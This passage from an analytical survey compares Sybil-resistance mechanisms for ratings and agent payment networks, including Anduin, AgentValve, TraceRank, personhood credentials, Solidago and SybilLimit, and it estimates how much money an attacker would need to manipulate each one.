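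Earlier systems applied the same limit to different problems. According to Zhang and colleagues, SumUp used flow over a trust network to bound the influence of votes, and Bazaar used it to limit fraud in online marketplaces. Bazaar builds its network from past successful transactions and compares the maximum flow between a buyer and a seller with the price of the proposed purchase. If the flow is $60, Bazaar allows a $50 purchase and flags an $80 purchase as risky. It also reserves the capacity each purchase uses and removes it permanently if the buyer reports fraud. Bazaar checks whether a given purchase is safe, but it doesn't rank several safe sellers.

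### Anduin's payment network

Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) turn the idea into a ranking in *Anduin*. They work at the research arm of Circle, which issues the digital dollar used in most of the payments they study. Those payments run over x402, a protocol that lets software pay for individual web requests without requiring human approval. A server answers a request with a price, the buyer's software repeats the request with a signed payment, and a blockchain records the transfer.

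Anduin places buyers on one side of a network and sellers on the other. A link joins a buyer to every seller it has paid, and the link's weight is usually the amount paid over the last 90 days. A buyer's known sellers are those it has paid. Its co-users are other buyers who have paid at least one of the same sellers, and its candidates are the sellers that co-users have paid but it has not. The evidence for a candidate is the set of three-link routes from the buyer to a known seller, then to a co-user, then to the candidate.

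Simpler ways of using the same records fail for the price of a few transaction fees:

- If the score is the number of payments a seller has received, the attacker pays itself repeatedly.
- If the score is the number of co-users who have paid the candidate, each fake buyer makes one tiny payment to a known seller and another to the attacker's service.
- If the score is the total that co-users have spent at the candidate, a single fake buyer makes a tiny payment to a known seller and then a huge one to the attacker's service.

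Anduin's three ratings avoid this by capping each co-user's contribution at the amount it has spent at the buyer's known sellers. To see how the ratings differ, suppose the buyer has paid a known seller $4. One co-user has paid $8 to that seller and $8 to the candidate, and another has paid $1 to each.

The flow rating is the maximum flow from the buyer to the candidate. Every route starts with the buyer's $4 link, so the rating is 4.

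The summed rating adds up a contribution from each co-user. For each seller that both the buyer and the co-user have paid, it takes the smaller of their payments, then totals these amounts. The contribution is the smaller of this total and the co-user's spending at the candidate. The larger co-user contributes 4 and the smaller one 1, so the rating is 5.

The amplified rating first multiplies the buyer's link to a known seller by the number of co-users who have paid both that seller and the candidate. There are two, so the $4 link has a capacity of 8. The co-users could carry 8 and 1, a total of 9, but the enlarged link caps the rating at 8. The larger co-user can now use capacity that the smaller one doesn't use.

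### The cap on a forged rating

Suppose an attacker owns a service T, and the attacker's accounts have paid a total of m to the sellers a buyer already uses. Ramji and colleagues prove that none of the three ratings of T can exceed m for this buyer.

1. Every route to T ends with a payment from a co-user. The proof assumes that no honest co-user has paid T, so this co-user must belong to the attacker.
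2. The route must therefore cross a link between a known seller and one of the attacker's accounts. The attacker can create such a link only by paying the seller, and the link's capacity is the amount paid. All these links together have a capacity of m.
3. Removing them would separate T from the buyer, so they form a cut, and the flow rating can't exceed m.
4. The amplified rating enlarges only the links that leave the buyer, so the same cut still has a capacity of m. In the summed rating, each fake co-user contributes at most what it has paid to the known sellers, and those amounts also add up to m.

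An attacker who spends $100 can't get a rating above 100, whether it uses one account or 10,000, because the argument doesn't depend on the number of identities. Under the summed rating, the attacker can reach this cap by dividing the $100 among accounts and having each pay its part to a known seller, then the same amount to T. This works as long as no part exceeds what the buyer itself has paid that seller.

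The flow rating has a second cap, the buyer's own total spending, because every route begins with one of the buyer's payments. This cap makes the rating stricter but less useful, since many good candidates reach it and tie. This happened for 78% of the buyers in the study.

The cost of an attack depends on the rating of the best honest candidate as well as on the cap on the score. An attacker needs to spend just over $300 to pass a candidate rated 300, but only just over $2 to pass one rated 2. As with the median, honest activity provides the protection, but here what matters is how much money from honest transactions has passed through the buyer's own neighbourhood, not how many people have rated the item.

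### Accuracy and attack costs

The study's records cover 66.1 million payments on 16 blockchains between 23 March and 26 August 2026. The payments total $6.1 million, from 162,882 buyers to 50,390 sellers, with a median of one cent. Ramji and colleagues computed the ratings from the 90 days up to 21 June and checked which new seller each buyer paid first in the following 30 days. They considered only sellers that at least two buyers had paid. Of 136,646 buyers in the 90-day window, 3,656 bought anything in the next 30 days and only 813 paid a new seller of this kind, so the test covers the unusually active 0.6% of buyers.

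To calculate the attack costs, they added a fictitious service to the records and found the least an attacker would have to spend to raise it to a given rank using unlimited fake buyers. They set the transaction fee at 1.7 cents, the average across the blockchains involved. The figures below use link weights that include this fee.

| | Counting co-users | Flow rating | Summed rating | Amplified rating |
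|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer's next seller ranked first | 23.2% | 4.8% | 20.0% | 22.8% |
| Cost of first place, all 813 buyers | $358 | $4,673 | $4,330 | $8,259 |
| Cost of a place in the top 10, all 813 buyers | $100 | $1,701 | $961 | $1,145 |
| Cost of a place in the top 25, all 813 buyers | $50 | $898 | $494 | $554 |
| Cost of first place, 79 largest buyers | $53 | $4,096 | $3,183 | $5,490 |
| Cost of first place, single largest buyer | $1.86 | $289 | $289 | $291 |

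Candidate lists had 381 sellers on average, so a random order would put the right one first about 0.3% of the time. The amplified rating did so for 22.8% of buyers, practically the same as counting co-users, but cost 23 times as much to attack. With a different link weight it reached 23.6%, which differs from counting co-users by only about three buyers out of 813. Anduin makes manipulation more expensive and seems to lose little accuracy.

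Accuracy here means predicting what buyers do next, which isn't the same as finding good sellers. A buyer who paid once, got nothing useful and never returned still counts as a link in the seller's favour, and about half of all links consist of a single payment. The researchers removed payments from an address to itself, but they couldn't remove those between different addresses of the same principal, so some of the behaviour that the ratings predict may be self-dealing.

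The cost of $8,259 is 20% of the $41,331 that the 813 buyers spent in 90 days. The percentage is much lower for the most attractive target, the largest buyer, which spent $12,612. First place on its list costs $291, or 2.3% of its spending. An attacker breaks even if this buyer's future business brings in $291 in profit. The costs of targeting different buyers also overlap, because one payment to a popular seller makes a fake account a co-user of everyone who buys there.

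An attacker may not need first place. If a buyer's software takes the top 25 candidates and then chooses by price or description, the attacker needs only $554 to appear on all 813 lists, an average of 68 cents per buyer. If the rating counted co-users instead, the same attack would cost $50. The amplified rating therefore makes the attack 11 times as expensive, but both sums are small.

The calculation also covers only one fictitious service. Nasrulin and colleagues describe a similar attack on maximum-flow reputation, in which an attacker creates many identities that each gain the same score. Anduin computes each candidate's rating separately, so the money a fake buyer has spent at known sellers counts again for every service it supports. An attacker who has paid for first place with one service can therefore put 24 others beside it, for only the cost of fees, by having the same fake buyers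 pay them too. A buyer who has a bad experience with the first service might then move on to the second, which the same attacker owns.

### The choice of link weight

The cap of m applies directly when link weights are amounts of money, but some other weights predict buyers' choices better. The 23.6% figure comes from a logarithmic weight, ln(1 + x) for a total payment of x, which keeps a few large payments from dominating. Because this function is concave, splitting a payment among many identities increases its total weight, as with stake. Suppose the buyer and an honest co-user have each paid a known seller $100, and the co-user has also paid the candidate $100. Under the summed rating, that co-user contributes ln(101), or about 4.6. Ten fake buyers who each pay 60 cents to the known seller and 60 cents to the attacker's service contribute 10 · ln(1.6), or about 4.7. The attacker has spent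 $6 plus fees to match $100 of honest spending.

Counting the different days on which a buyer paid a seller gives the best accuracy, 25.5% for the amplified rating. Ramji and colleagues didn't estimate attack costs for this method because they saw no way to put a price on waiting, which they regard as a real constraint on attackers. But an attacker with many identities doesn't have to wait. If the buyer has paid a known seller on 30 days, an honest co-user who has also paid both that seller and the candidate on 30 days adds 30 to the summed rating. Thirty fake buyers who each pay both sellers on a single day together add the same amount, and the fees for their 60 payments come to about $1.

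### When the cap no longer holds

The theorem rests on premises about honest buyers and sellers, and an attacker may be able to make them false.

The proof excludes payments from honest co-users to the attacker's service on the grounds that they would reflect genuine service. The refunded purchases on Amazon are a counterexample. Suppose the buyer and a co-user have each paid the same seller $500. If the attacker persuades the co-user to spend $500 at its service and returns the money through another channel with a $5 reward, the summed rating rises by 500. The attacker has paid nothing to the buyer's known sellers, so m is still zero. Buying an old account with a suitable payment history would have the same effect, since someone else has already made the payments that created its links. This attack is harder to scale than opening accounts because each co-user has to be recruited or bought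 separately, but software agents that accept any profitable offer might be easy to recruit.

The theorem also assumes that the attacker controls none of the buyer's known sellers. This is hard to meet in a market where the typical payment is one cent and buyers often try a seller once. An attacker can offer a cheap service that works, wait until the buyer pays for it, and then use that service to promote another. Payments from the attacker's fake buyers to this known seller now return to the attacker, so they cost only fees.

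Under the flow rating, the compromised seller can pass on no more than the buyer once paid it. Under the summed and amplified ratings, each fake co-user can add as much as that amount again. If the buyer paid the seller $1, a thousand fake buyers can each pay $1 to the compromised seller and $1 to the promoted service, which gives the service a rating of 1,000. At 1.7 cents per transaction, the fees are $34. Without the compromised seller, the same rating would have cost $1,000. The attack isn't worthwhile if the buyer originally paid only a cent, because each fake buyer then incurs 3.4 cents in fees and adds at most one cent to the rating. For larger payments, though, a single dishonest seller known to the buyer is enough to defeat the protection of the summed and amplified ratings, which are the two with useful accuracy.

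Finally, the cost estimates treat money paid to honest sellers as a pure loss. This doesn't affect the cap on the rating, but it can overstate the cost of reaching it, because the attacker receives a service for its money, perhaps data or computing time that it needs anyway or can resell. If the attacker recovers 90% of what it spends, the $8,259 attack costs about $826. A company that already spends $10,000 on such services could make its normal purchases through fake buyers and forge a high rating at almost no extra cost.

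### Newcomers without a history

A buyer who has never paid anyone has no known sellers and therefore no ratings. Ramji and colleagues suggest that new buyers start from curated lists, and point out that a single payment is enough to produce the first recommendations. These are also the easiest to manipulate, because the attacker needs to reach only one seller's customers. If the curator's list includes a dishonest seller, the second premise fails from the start.

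A new seller has no rating until some co-user has paid it. In the study, 9.3% of the 813 buyers chose a next seller that wasn't among their candidates, even with 90 days of records. With 15 days, the share was 29.5%. These figures understate the difficulty for newcomers, because the test left out sellers with fewer than two buyers. An honest newcomer could get into the ranking the way an attacker would, by buying from established sellers. Anduin can't distinguish the two, so the newcomer would face the same price as the attacker.

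Longer records reach more sellers, but more sellers then compete on each list. With 30 days of records, the amplified rating ranked the right seller first for 24.7% of buyers, slightly more than with 90 days. An attacker also has to renew its payments more often when the window is short.

### Limiting the money at risk

AgentValve addresses the parallel attack by limiting losses instead of scores. Zhang and colleagues designed it for markets in which AI agents pay one another and very little published feedback comes with proof of payment. Each link in its network has a capacity representing how much one agent trusts another. An agent can make a payment only if some set of routes to the receiver has enough free capacity to cover it. A blockchain program then reserves that capacity. Positive or neutral feedback from the payer frees the capacity for later use, while negative feedback permanently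 removes it.

In the example with two links of capacity 10, honest agents can have at most $20 at risk with the adversary at any time. If the adversary opens 50 services and gives them all perfect feedback, the combined limit is still $20, because payments to all of them use the same capacity. Under Anduin, by contrast, each of the 50 could have the same high rating.

The limit rises if honest agents extend more trust. An attacker can deliver good service until its customers have given it more capacity, and then cheat them up to the new limit. Fake identities don't speed this up, because it takes real sales to real customers. The protection works against invented reputation, but not against a seller that changes its behaviour.

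Because complaints remove capacity, a malicious buyer can also use up the trust between honest agents by complaining about honest sellers. AgentValve lets a buyer gain capacity into the honest part of the network only by paying honest sellers and giving positive feedback. It also restricts routes to at most H links. Each dollar of capacity the attacker uses up through complaints can therefore remove at most H − 1 dollars of capacity between honest agents. If H is 4, an attacker who has paid $100 to honest sellers can destroy up to $300 of honest capacity.

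Zhang and colleagues tested a prototype on a network derived from Ethereum transactions between January and August 2026, and on artificial workloads. With up to 10,000 Sybil identities, the money at risk stayed within the limit, but attacks designed to destroy capacity destroyed as much as the theory allows. Approving a common payment cost 4 to 21 cents, which is acceptable for a $20 purchase but is 4 to 21 times the median payment in the Anduin data.

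AgentValve also relies on an initial set of agents, called TrustRoots, that receive capacity when the system is set up. Newcomers can pay for a first link from one of them. This solves part of the newcomer problem that Anduin leaves to curated lists, but someone must choose the TrustRoots, and the guarantee assumes that they are honest.

### Letting reputable payers decide

Shi and Joo (2025), in *Sybil-Resistant Service Discovery for Agent Economies*, rely even more heavily on a chosen starting point. Their ranking method, TraceRank, gives some accounts a seed reputation based on outside information, such as their trading record, their standing on social networks or their contributions to software projects. All other accounts start at zero. Each payment then passes on part of the payer's reputation. For an account i with seed sᵢ, the reputation is

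rᵢ = sᵢ + α · Σⱼ wⱼᵢ rⱼ,

where α is a constant between 0 and 1, and wⱼᵢ is payer j's share of everything i has received. Before computing these shares, TraceRank takes the logarithm of one plus each payment and gives older payments less weight.

Shi and Joo motivate TraceRank by comparing two services. One attracts 10,000 payments of $1 from new accounts by promising free tokens, and the other receives 50 payments averaging $100 from experienced traders. The first ranks higher by number of payments and by total volume. TraceRank ranks the second higher because the new accounts have almost no reputation to pass on. Shi and Joo conclude that any number of accounts with zero seeds adds nothing to a service's reputation. They leave measuring how well TraceRank finds good services to future work.

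The formula weakens this protection because the shares wⱼᵢ add up to 1, so a service receives α times the average reputation of its payers, not the total. If α = 0.85 and every payer has a reputation of 100, a service with 50 payers gets 85, and so does a service with a single payer who has paid it one cent. The second service can then send a cent to each of a thousand new accounts with no other income, and each gets 0.85 · 85, or about 72. These accounts can pass that reputation on to other services, even though their seeds are still zero. An attacker who bribes one reputable payer, or finds a careless one, can therefore create many reputable Sybil identities.

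The averaging also allows bad-mouthing. If the honest service's 50 payments are all recent and exactly $100 each, a rival can halve its reputation by having new accounts send it 333 payments of $1. TraceRank weights payments logarithmically, so these small payments make up half of the total weight. The attack costs the rival $333 plus fees, while the traders spent $5,000. Replacing the average with a sum would prevent this, but an attacker's reputable Sybils could then add to a score without limit.

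Traupman found related weaknesses in EigenTrust, an older system that also spreads reputation outward from a chosen set of trusted members. In his simulations, an attacker with 50 Sybil identities more than doubled its own reputation. When the attacker belonged to the trusted set, its Sybils had, on average, nine times the reputation of an outsider's. He calls the power of trusted members an invitation to corruption. In TraceRank, every account with a high seed has that power. An attacker may also be able to buy the outside information behind the seeds, such as a following on a social network.

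## Verifying the people behind the identities

Stake and payments limit an attacker by the money it has. An operator can also try to limit it by the people it has, by allowing each person only a fixed number of identities. If an attacker controls or rents m people, and each can hold L credentials that the site accepts, then

k ≤ mL,

however many accounts its software could open.

If n honest people leave one rating each and m attackers hold at most L credentials each, the contamination fraction is at most mL/(n + mL), and the median's guarantee applies as long as mL is below n. L matters because attackers use every credential they can get, while most honest people use one. The median can withstand attackers who make up just under half of the participants if L = 1, but only just under a quarter if L = 3.

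Only a uniqueness check limits k, because it establishes that an applicant has not already enrolled. Many common checks on accounts don't establish this. Authentication shows that whoever is logging in has the same key or password as before, and an attacker with a thousand accounts can pass it a thousand times. Identification establishes who someone is, but a seller can show the same passport for fifty accounts if nobody compares them. A uniqueness check doesn't require the applicant's name, but somebody has to compare new applicants with earlier ones because, as Douceur argued, strangers on a network can't prove to each other that they are distinct.

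### How a personhood credential works

Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, describe a digital credential that shows only that its holder is a real person who has not received one from the same issuer before. It works in four steps:

1. A person applies to an issuer, such as a government agency or a non-profit organisation. The issuer checks for earlier enrolment by looking up an identity document, comparing a fingerprint or iris with those of previous applicants, or relying on existing members to vouch for the newcomer.
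2. The issuer lets the person add one public key to a list of valid keys. Only the person knows the matching private key. The issuer can record that someone has used a given passport to enrol without recording which key that person added.
3. To use the credential on a website, the holder sends a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the site that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The statement here is that the holder has a private key matching some key on the list.
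4. The holder also sends a nullifier, a code computed from the credential and the site's identity. The same credential always gives the same code on one site, so the site can refuse a second account. Other sites receive different codes, and they can't match them even if they cooperate with the issuer.

The nullifier serves as a pseudonym for that site. If the site bans an account, the same credential can't open another one.

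L is the number of credentials one person can get from all the issuers a site accepts. A site that accepts three issuers may have to allow three accounts per person. Adler and colleagues still favour several issuers, because a single one could exclude people or misuse its power. They point out that L stays low if few people qualify with more than one issuer, for example because each issuer accepts only residents of its own state.

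Replacing lost credentials can raise L over time. An issuer that doesn't know which key belongs to whom can't easily cancel the right one when someone reports a loss. If it just issues a new key, the nullifier changes, and the person can rate the same item again while the old rating still counts. Storing more information about holders would prevent this but reduce their privacy somewhat.

The design in *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) has a similar problem. It limits each person to k identities per site in each period (k here is not the number of fake ratings). If k is one and the period is a month, a site that keeps ratings for two years could hold 24 from the same person. The site would have to count only current ratings or use much longer periods.

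### The price of renting a person

Suppose an attacker can rent a person's credentials for a price p, and each credential allows one rating of an item. Matching n honest ratings takes n/L people, so the outnumbering cost is

np/L.

With 1,000 honest raters and p = $5, the attack costs $5,000 if L = 1 and $1,000 if L = 5. Unverified accounts at a cent each would cost $10. The attacker can spread the rental cost by reusing the accounts on other items, but the site can then see that the same pseudonyms keep appearing together.

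The price depends mainly on what the holder gives up. Adler and colleagues argue that a limit of one credential per issuer makes credentials scarce and gives people a reason not to sell their only one. This is persuasive for a permanent sale, but a holder can also open an account on one site, sell it and keep the credential for everything else. Because pseudonyms differ between sites, a ban on that site has no effect elsewhere. A holder who never planned to rate anything there loses only a few minutes, so p could be close to the pay for that much work in the poorest place where the issuer enrols people.

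The same kind of labour has made other checks very cheap to pass. Porcelli cites a market that, by 2010, sold human solutions to CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to block bots, for as little as a dollar per thousand. Renting credentials should cost far more per account. One worker can solve puzzles all day but can supply only L accounts to a given site, so the attacker has to keep finding new people.

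Idena is a network that verifies people without documents or biometrics. *Who Watches the Watchmen?* (2020) describes its regular online ceremonies, in which members solve tests designed to be hard for software and receive cryptocurrency for taking part. Holding the ceremonies at fixed times is meant to stop one person from passing as several. *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) warned that an attacker could hire gig workers to take such tests under the attacker's direction, and Porcelli reports that "puppeteers" did rent Idena keys. The ceremonies could show that many people were present, but not that they would act independently afterwards.

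An issuer can raise p by requiring holders to re-authenticate regularly, so that a buyer needs the original person each time. This works well against someone who wants to run an account for years, but not against someone who wants a single rating today. Letting holders reclaim credentials they have lost or sold has the same limitation, because the buyer may already have used them. For some attackers, p is zero. A thousand real fans who agree to give a rival's product one star need no payment, and each passes every test of personhood.

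### Deployment, privacy and exclusion

The largest system of this kind is probably World, formerly Worldcoin, which scans people's irises. It announced 6 million sign-ups in July 2024, according to Adler and colleagues, and Porcelli cites a later count by World of about 18 million verified people, or roughly one person in 450 worldwide. If an item's 1,000 honest raters were typical of the world's population, just two or three could rate it on a site that accepted only World's credentials, and an attacker could outnumber them by paying a handful of verified people.

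Government credentials could reach more people. EU law requires every member state to offer residents a free digital identity wallet containing identification data. Porcelli proposes that an issuer check this data once and give the holder anonymous tokens to use on websites. The scheme can't yet reliably limit how many tokens each person gets, because that requires wallets that give each person only one pseudonym with the issuer. Otherwise, a person could return for more tokens without the issuer noticing. The law also requires the identification data to be unique only within each state, so anyone who qualified in two states might obtain two sets of tokens.

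Wide coverage and a low L can conflict. Suppose a site accepts one issuer, and 400 of an item's 1,000 honest raters qualify. An attacker must rent about 400 people to outnumber them. If the site accepts two more issuers so that all 1,000 can rate, and each rented person can qualify with all three and rate three times, the attacker needs only about 334 people, so the site is fairer but slightly easier to attack. Around 850 million people have no official identity document, according to Adler and colleagues, and a site that relies on documents excludes them unless it accepts another form of proof.

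Users also lose privacy if operators choose simpler methods than anonymous credentials. Porcelli reports that in US states that require age checks, one company serves more than 60% of the sites that verify ages. It often collects face photographs, identity documents and the name of the site someone is visiting. Preventing rental can also be intrusive. *BioBind* (2026) describes a draft World specification in which software in a protected part of a cloud server compares faces and has access to the raw biometric data. World has a separate face check that runs on the user's phone.

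All of these systems rely on the issuer to be honest. Adler and colleagues warn that an issuer might create fraudulent credentials. In that case k ≤ mL no longer holds, because some credentials have no person behind them. Anonymity makes such credentials harder to spot in use. Outside auditors could compare the number of valid keys with the number of eligible people, but this would detect only large frauds. The identity gate in the hospital experiment also relied on an honest issuer.

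### Voting when some of the accounts are fake

An operator that can't exclude every fake may still know roughly how many remain. Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon (2019), in *Sybil-Resilient Reality-Aware Social Choice*, study communities in which Sybils make up a known share σ of the voters. If everyone votes, σ is the contamination fraction. Their rule changes the status quo only if more than

(1 + σ)/2

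of all votes favour the change. To see why, suppose that every Sybil votes for it. They contribute σ, and half of the honest voters contribute (1 − σ)/2. These add up to (1 + σ)/2, so any larger total must include a majority of the honest voters. A lower threshold would not be safe, because the Sybils could then win with slightly less than half of the honest votes.

Suppose that σ = 0.2 and 1,000 accounts vote on whether to add a service to a recommended list. The service needs more than 60% of the vote, or more than 600 votes. Even if all 200 Sybils vote for it, it needs more than 400 of the 800 honest votes. The higher threshold also makes it harder for honest voters to make changes they want. If all 200 Sybils vote against a good service, more than 600 of the 800 honest voters, or 75%, have to support it. At σ = 1/3 the threshold rises to two thirds, so even unanimous honest support is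 not enough. The Sybils can then block every change, although they still can't force one.

*Safe Voting* (2020) illustrates the drawback of a strict threshold with an example of three honest voters and two Sybils. If a proposal needs more than 90% of the votes to pass, the two Sybils can block any proposal. Overruling them would take 19 honest supporters.

Low turnout among honest voters also strengthens the Sybils. Shahaf and colleagues assume that everyone votes, but honest people often have no reason to, while Sybils always do. If only half of the honest voters in the example take part, the 200 Sybils cast a third of the 600 votes. The operator should then require two thirds instead of 60%, which gives the Sybils a veto.

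For numerical scores, Shahaf and colleagues adapt the median. If the median of all votes is above the current score, their rule drops the highest fraction σ of the votes and takes the median of the rest. The score moves to this new median only if it is still above the current score. For decreases, the rule works the same way but drops the lowest votes. Suppose the current score is 3. If 450 honest voters want 3, 350 want 4, and 200 Sybils vote 5, the ordinary median is 4. After the rule drops the 200 highest votes, the median is 3, so the score doesn't change, which is what the honest majority wants.

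A new product has no current score, so the operator has to choose a starting value. The operator also has to estimate σ, and Shahaf and colleagues suggest doing this by examining a random sample of voters. If 80 of 400 sampled accounts turn out to be fake, the estimate is 20%, with a margin of error of about 4 points. A cautious operator would assume 24% and require 62% of the votes. But a sample counts only the fakes that the examiner recognises, and an attacker can open more accounts afterwards. Sampling is therefore much more useful if a cap on credentials already prevents σ from rising quickly.

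### Giving untrusted accounts a little weight

An operator can also limit an account's influence instead of simply accepting or rejecting the account. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2024) describes a scoring system that sets each rater's voting right based on how strong the evidence is that the account isn't a Sybil. Tournesol, a website where volunteers compare YouTube videos, has used the system since September 2023 and had more than 10,000 active users when the paper was written.

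A user gets full trust, a value of 1, by confirming an e-mail address in a domain where people can't easily create many addresses. An address at the World Health Organization counts, but one from a public e-mail service doesn't. Trusted users can then vouch for others. A user with trust t who vouches for v people gives each of them 0.8t/(5 + v). A fully trusted user gives 0.13 when vouching for one person, and 0.04 to each when vouching for fifteen. No one's trust can exceed 1.

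Sybils can vouch for each other too, but Hoang and colleagues prove that one user's vouches add at most four times that user's trust to the whole network, a limit that TraceRank lacks. A fully trusted attacker can create up to 4 units of trust in total, however many fake accounts it opens.

The e-mail domains act as issuers. If an administrator at one of them creates a thousand addresses, each address gets full trust, so the system's security depends on rules that Tournesol doesn't control.

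Accounts with little or no trust still get some influence. For each video, Solidago limits the total extra weight it gives them to 2 plus a tenth of the trusted weight. If 30 fully trusted people have rated a video publicly, this limit is 5. Ten thousand fake accounts with no trust would get 0.0005 each and together hold 5 of 35 units, or 14%. If a video has just one trusted rater, the limit is 2.1, so the untrusted accounts can hold 68% of the weight, and an ordinary weighted median would let them choose the score.

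### A bound that depends on weight instead of share

Solidago uses a different kind of median, which pulls every score towards zero unless enough raters push it away. Let xᵤ be the score given by rater u and wᵤ that rater's voting right. Without the terms that allow for uncertain ratings, the regularised median is the value y that minimises

y²/(2τ) + Σ wᵤ |xᵤ − y|,

where τ is a constant. (Hoang and colleagues call it L.) Without the first part of the formula, y would be the ordinary weighted median. If y doesn't coincide with anyone's rating, setting the slope to zero gives

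y = τ · (weight of ratings above y − weight of ratings below y).

Each rater therefore pulls with a force equal to their voting right, however extreme their rating. Hoang and colleagues prove that adding ratings with total weight W can't move the score by more than τW. Tournesol sets τ to 0.1. It also uses the 20th percentile instead of the median, to favour videos that most groups of users like, and the same bound applies.

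Suppose that τ is 0.1 and five honest raters with a weight of 1 each give a video a 2. The regularised median is 0.1 · 5 = 0.5. If five attackers with the same weight then rate it −10, the score falls to 0. An ordinary median would break down at this point, since half of the weight is fake. With 20 attackers instead of five, the fakes hold 80% of the weight, and the score is 0.1 · (5 − 20) = −1.5. It has moved by 2 from the original 0.5, which is the most the bound allows. Unlike the usual guarantee, this bound holds whatever share of the weight is fake.

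But the bound grows with W, so it offers little protection if attackers can get weight for free. A thousand accounts with full voting rights could move the score by up to 100, enough to reach −10 or any other rating the attacker is likely to want. At a cent per account, this costs $10. The regularised median therefore needs a separate limit on the attacker's weight, just as the ordinary median needs one on the attacker's share. Solidago provides such a limit for untrusted accounts. With 30 fully trusted raters, the extra weight of 5 can move the score at most 0.5 from where the trusted ratings alone would put it. With one trusted rater, the limit is 0.21, even though the untrusted accounts hold most of the weight.

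Honest raters have to overcome the same pull towards zero. In the example, five people agreed on a 2 but the score was only 0.5, and it would take 20 such people to bring it to 2. A larger τ reduces this distortion but gives attackers more influence. In simulations, Hoang and colleagues found that larger values of τ gave more accurate scores when most users were trustworthy, while smaller values resisted attacks better. The simulations assumed that everyone with an approved e-mail address was trustworthy.

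### Counting links to honest people

Other systems try to limit fake identities without an issuer by using friendships. *SybilLimit*, by Yu, Gibbons and colleagues, improves on their earlier protocol, SybilGuard. Both protocols use a social network in which a link between two accounts represents trust between two people. An attacker can create any number of fake accounts and link them to each other, but has to win an honest person's trust to link a fake account to that person's account. Yu and colleagues call links between fake and honest accounts attack edges, and both protocols limit the number of fake accounts that honest users accept per attack edge.

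In SybilGuard, every account keeps a fixed table that pairs each incoming link with an outgoing one, so two routes that cross the same link in the same direction follow the same path from then on. Each account follows one long route through the network and registers its key with the accounts along the way. An honest user accepts a stranger if their routes meet and the account at the meeting point has the stranger's key.

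Two honest users' routes almost always meet if they are long enough, roughly √n · log n steps in a network of n honest people. A fake account's route must cross an attack edge to meet an honest route, unless the honest route has entered the fake region, which is unlikely when there are few attack edges. Fake routes that cross the same edge then merge and differ only in how many steps they have left. Since each route has room for one key, the number of fake accounts accepted through one edge is smaller than the number of steps in a route, however many accounts the attacker has.

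In a simulated network with a million honest users, SybilGuard accepted nearly 2,000 fakes per attack edge, so about 500 edges were enough for the fakes to outnumber the honest users. SybilLimit accepted about 10 per edge, so the fakes would need nearly 100,000 edges. But they would need only about 100 to outnumber the 1,000 honest raters of a single item. If gullible users accept friend requests for the equivalent of a dollar each, those 100 edges cost $100.

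Buying an existing account may be even cheaper. All of its links to honest people become attack edges, so an account with 100 friends could bring in about 1,000 fakes under SybilLimit, while a rented personhood credential brings in only one.

Both protocols also assume that the honest part of the network is fast mixing, which means that when someone moves along randomly chosen links, their starting point soon has almost no effect on where they are likely to be. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption was controversial, because real social networks contain close communities with few links between them. They tested it on data from Friendster, LiveJournal and a database of computer science publications, and found that 10 to 20 steps were enough for good mixing.

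This evidence is weaker than it looks because the protocols also need links that represent strong trust, and people on social networking sites often accept requests from near strangers. A network of only close relationships would have fewer links, and probably fewer between communities. An honest village of 1,000 people with 20 links to the outside would then look just like a group of Sybils. If outsiders accepted about ten accounts per link, they would admit only about 200 of the villagers.

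Links of trust also don't show that someone has only one account. Adler and colleagues note that a person may be able to obtain several credentials from separate social circles, such as coworkers and relatives. The people who vouch for each account know its owner, but they don't know about the other accounts. Adler and colleagues suggest that the systems most resistant to fraud may have to combine vouching with another check, such as biometrics, which some people join vouching networks to avoid.

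## Returning several answers and using a few trusted ratings

Stake requirements and identity checks are meant to keep honest raters in the majority. If these measures fail, no rule can compute one reliable score from the ratings alone. A system may still be able to return a short list of answers that includes a good one, and a few ratings from a trusted rater could then identify that answer.

### What a list can guarantee

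Charikar and colleagues call a problem list-decodably solvable, for given m and e, if an efficient algorithm can return a list of at most m answers, at least one of which is within e of the truth. The name comes from coding theory, where a receiver may decode a badly garbled message into a list of possible originals. The honest fraction is again α, and the adversary may choose its data after seeing the honest part.

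The list needs about 1/α answers because an attacker can hide the honest crowd among equally plausible fake ones. If α is 1/10, the attacker has enough accounts to create nine fake crowds. If the ten crowds are far apart, a list of nine answers leaves out one that could be correct.

About 1/α answers are also enough, because a fake group of raters can pass for the honest one only if it is about as large, and the data can contain only 1/α groups of that size. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, sketch a version of this argument for ratings that follow a bell curve. A candidate centre is plausible only if the data are everywhere at least α times as dense as a bell curve around it. If the candidates are far enough apart, at least half the area under each curve lies in a region where that curve is higher than all the others. These regions don't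 overlap, and each holds at least α/2 of the data, so there can be at most 2/α candidates.

With n honest ratings and k fake ones,

1/α = 1 + k/n,

so the length of the list grows in proportion to the number of fakes. With 100 honest raters, 900 Sybils lead to a list of order 10, and 9,900 lead to one of order 100.

### The error for ratings with bounded variance

The best answer on the list also becomes less accurate as α falls. Suppose every rater scores the same d items, so that each rater contributes d numbers, and the aim is to find the honest average for every item. Let σ² be an upper limit on the variance of honest ratings in any direction, meaning for any weighted sum of the items whose squared weights add up to 1. Charikar and colleagues prove that an efficient algorithm can return a list of order 1/α whose best answer lies within a distance of order

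σ · √(log(2/α)/α)

of the honest average. The distance is the straight-line distance over all d items together. The proof requires at least d honest raters, however many fakes there are, and if α is at least 0.51, a single answer is enough.

The algorithm first gives each rater a separate estimate of the truth. It chooses these estimates together, keeping each close to its rater's scores while penalising the size of an ellipse that contains them all. It then tests whether an average of many other raters' estimates would fit each rater's scores nearly as well, and reduces the weight of raters who fail. After several rounds, it clusters the remaining estimates and returns one answer per cluster. Sybils that agree with each other can pass the test if there are enough of them, but they then form their own cluster and account for only one of the returned answers.

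The following figures assume 100 honest raters and identities that cost one cent each. They omit the theorem's constants, so they show how fast the guarantee weakens but not its exact size.

| Fake raters | α | Cost to the attacker | Length of the list | Error of the best answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | $1 | 2 | 1.7σ |
| 900 | 0.1 | $9 | 10 | 5.5σ |
| 9,900 | 0.01 | $99 | 100 | 23σ |
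| 99,900 | 0.001 | $999 | 1,000 | 87σ |

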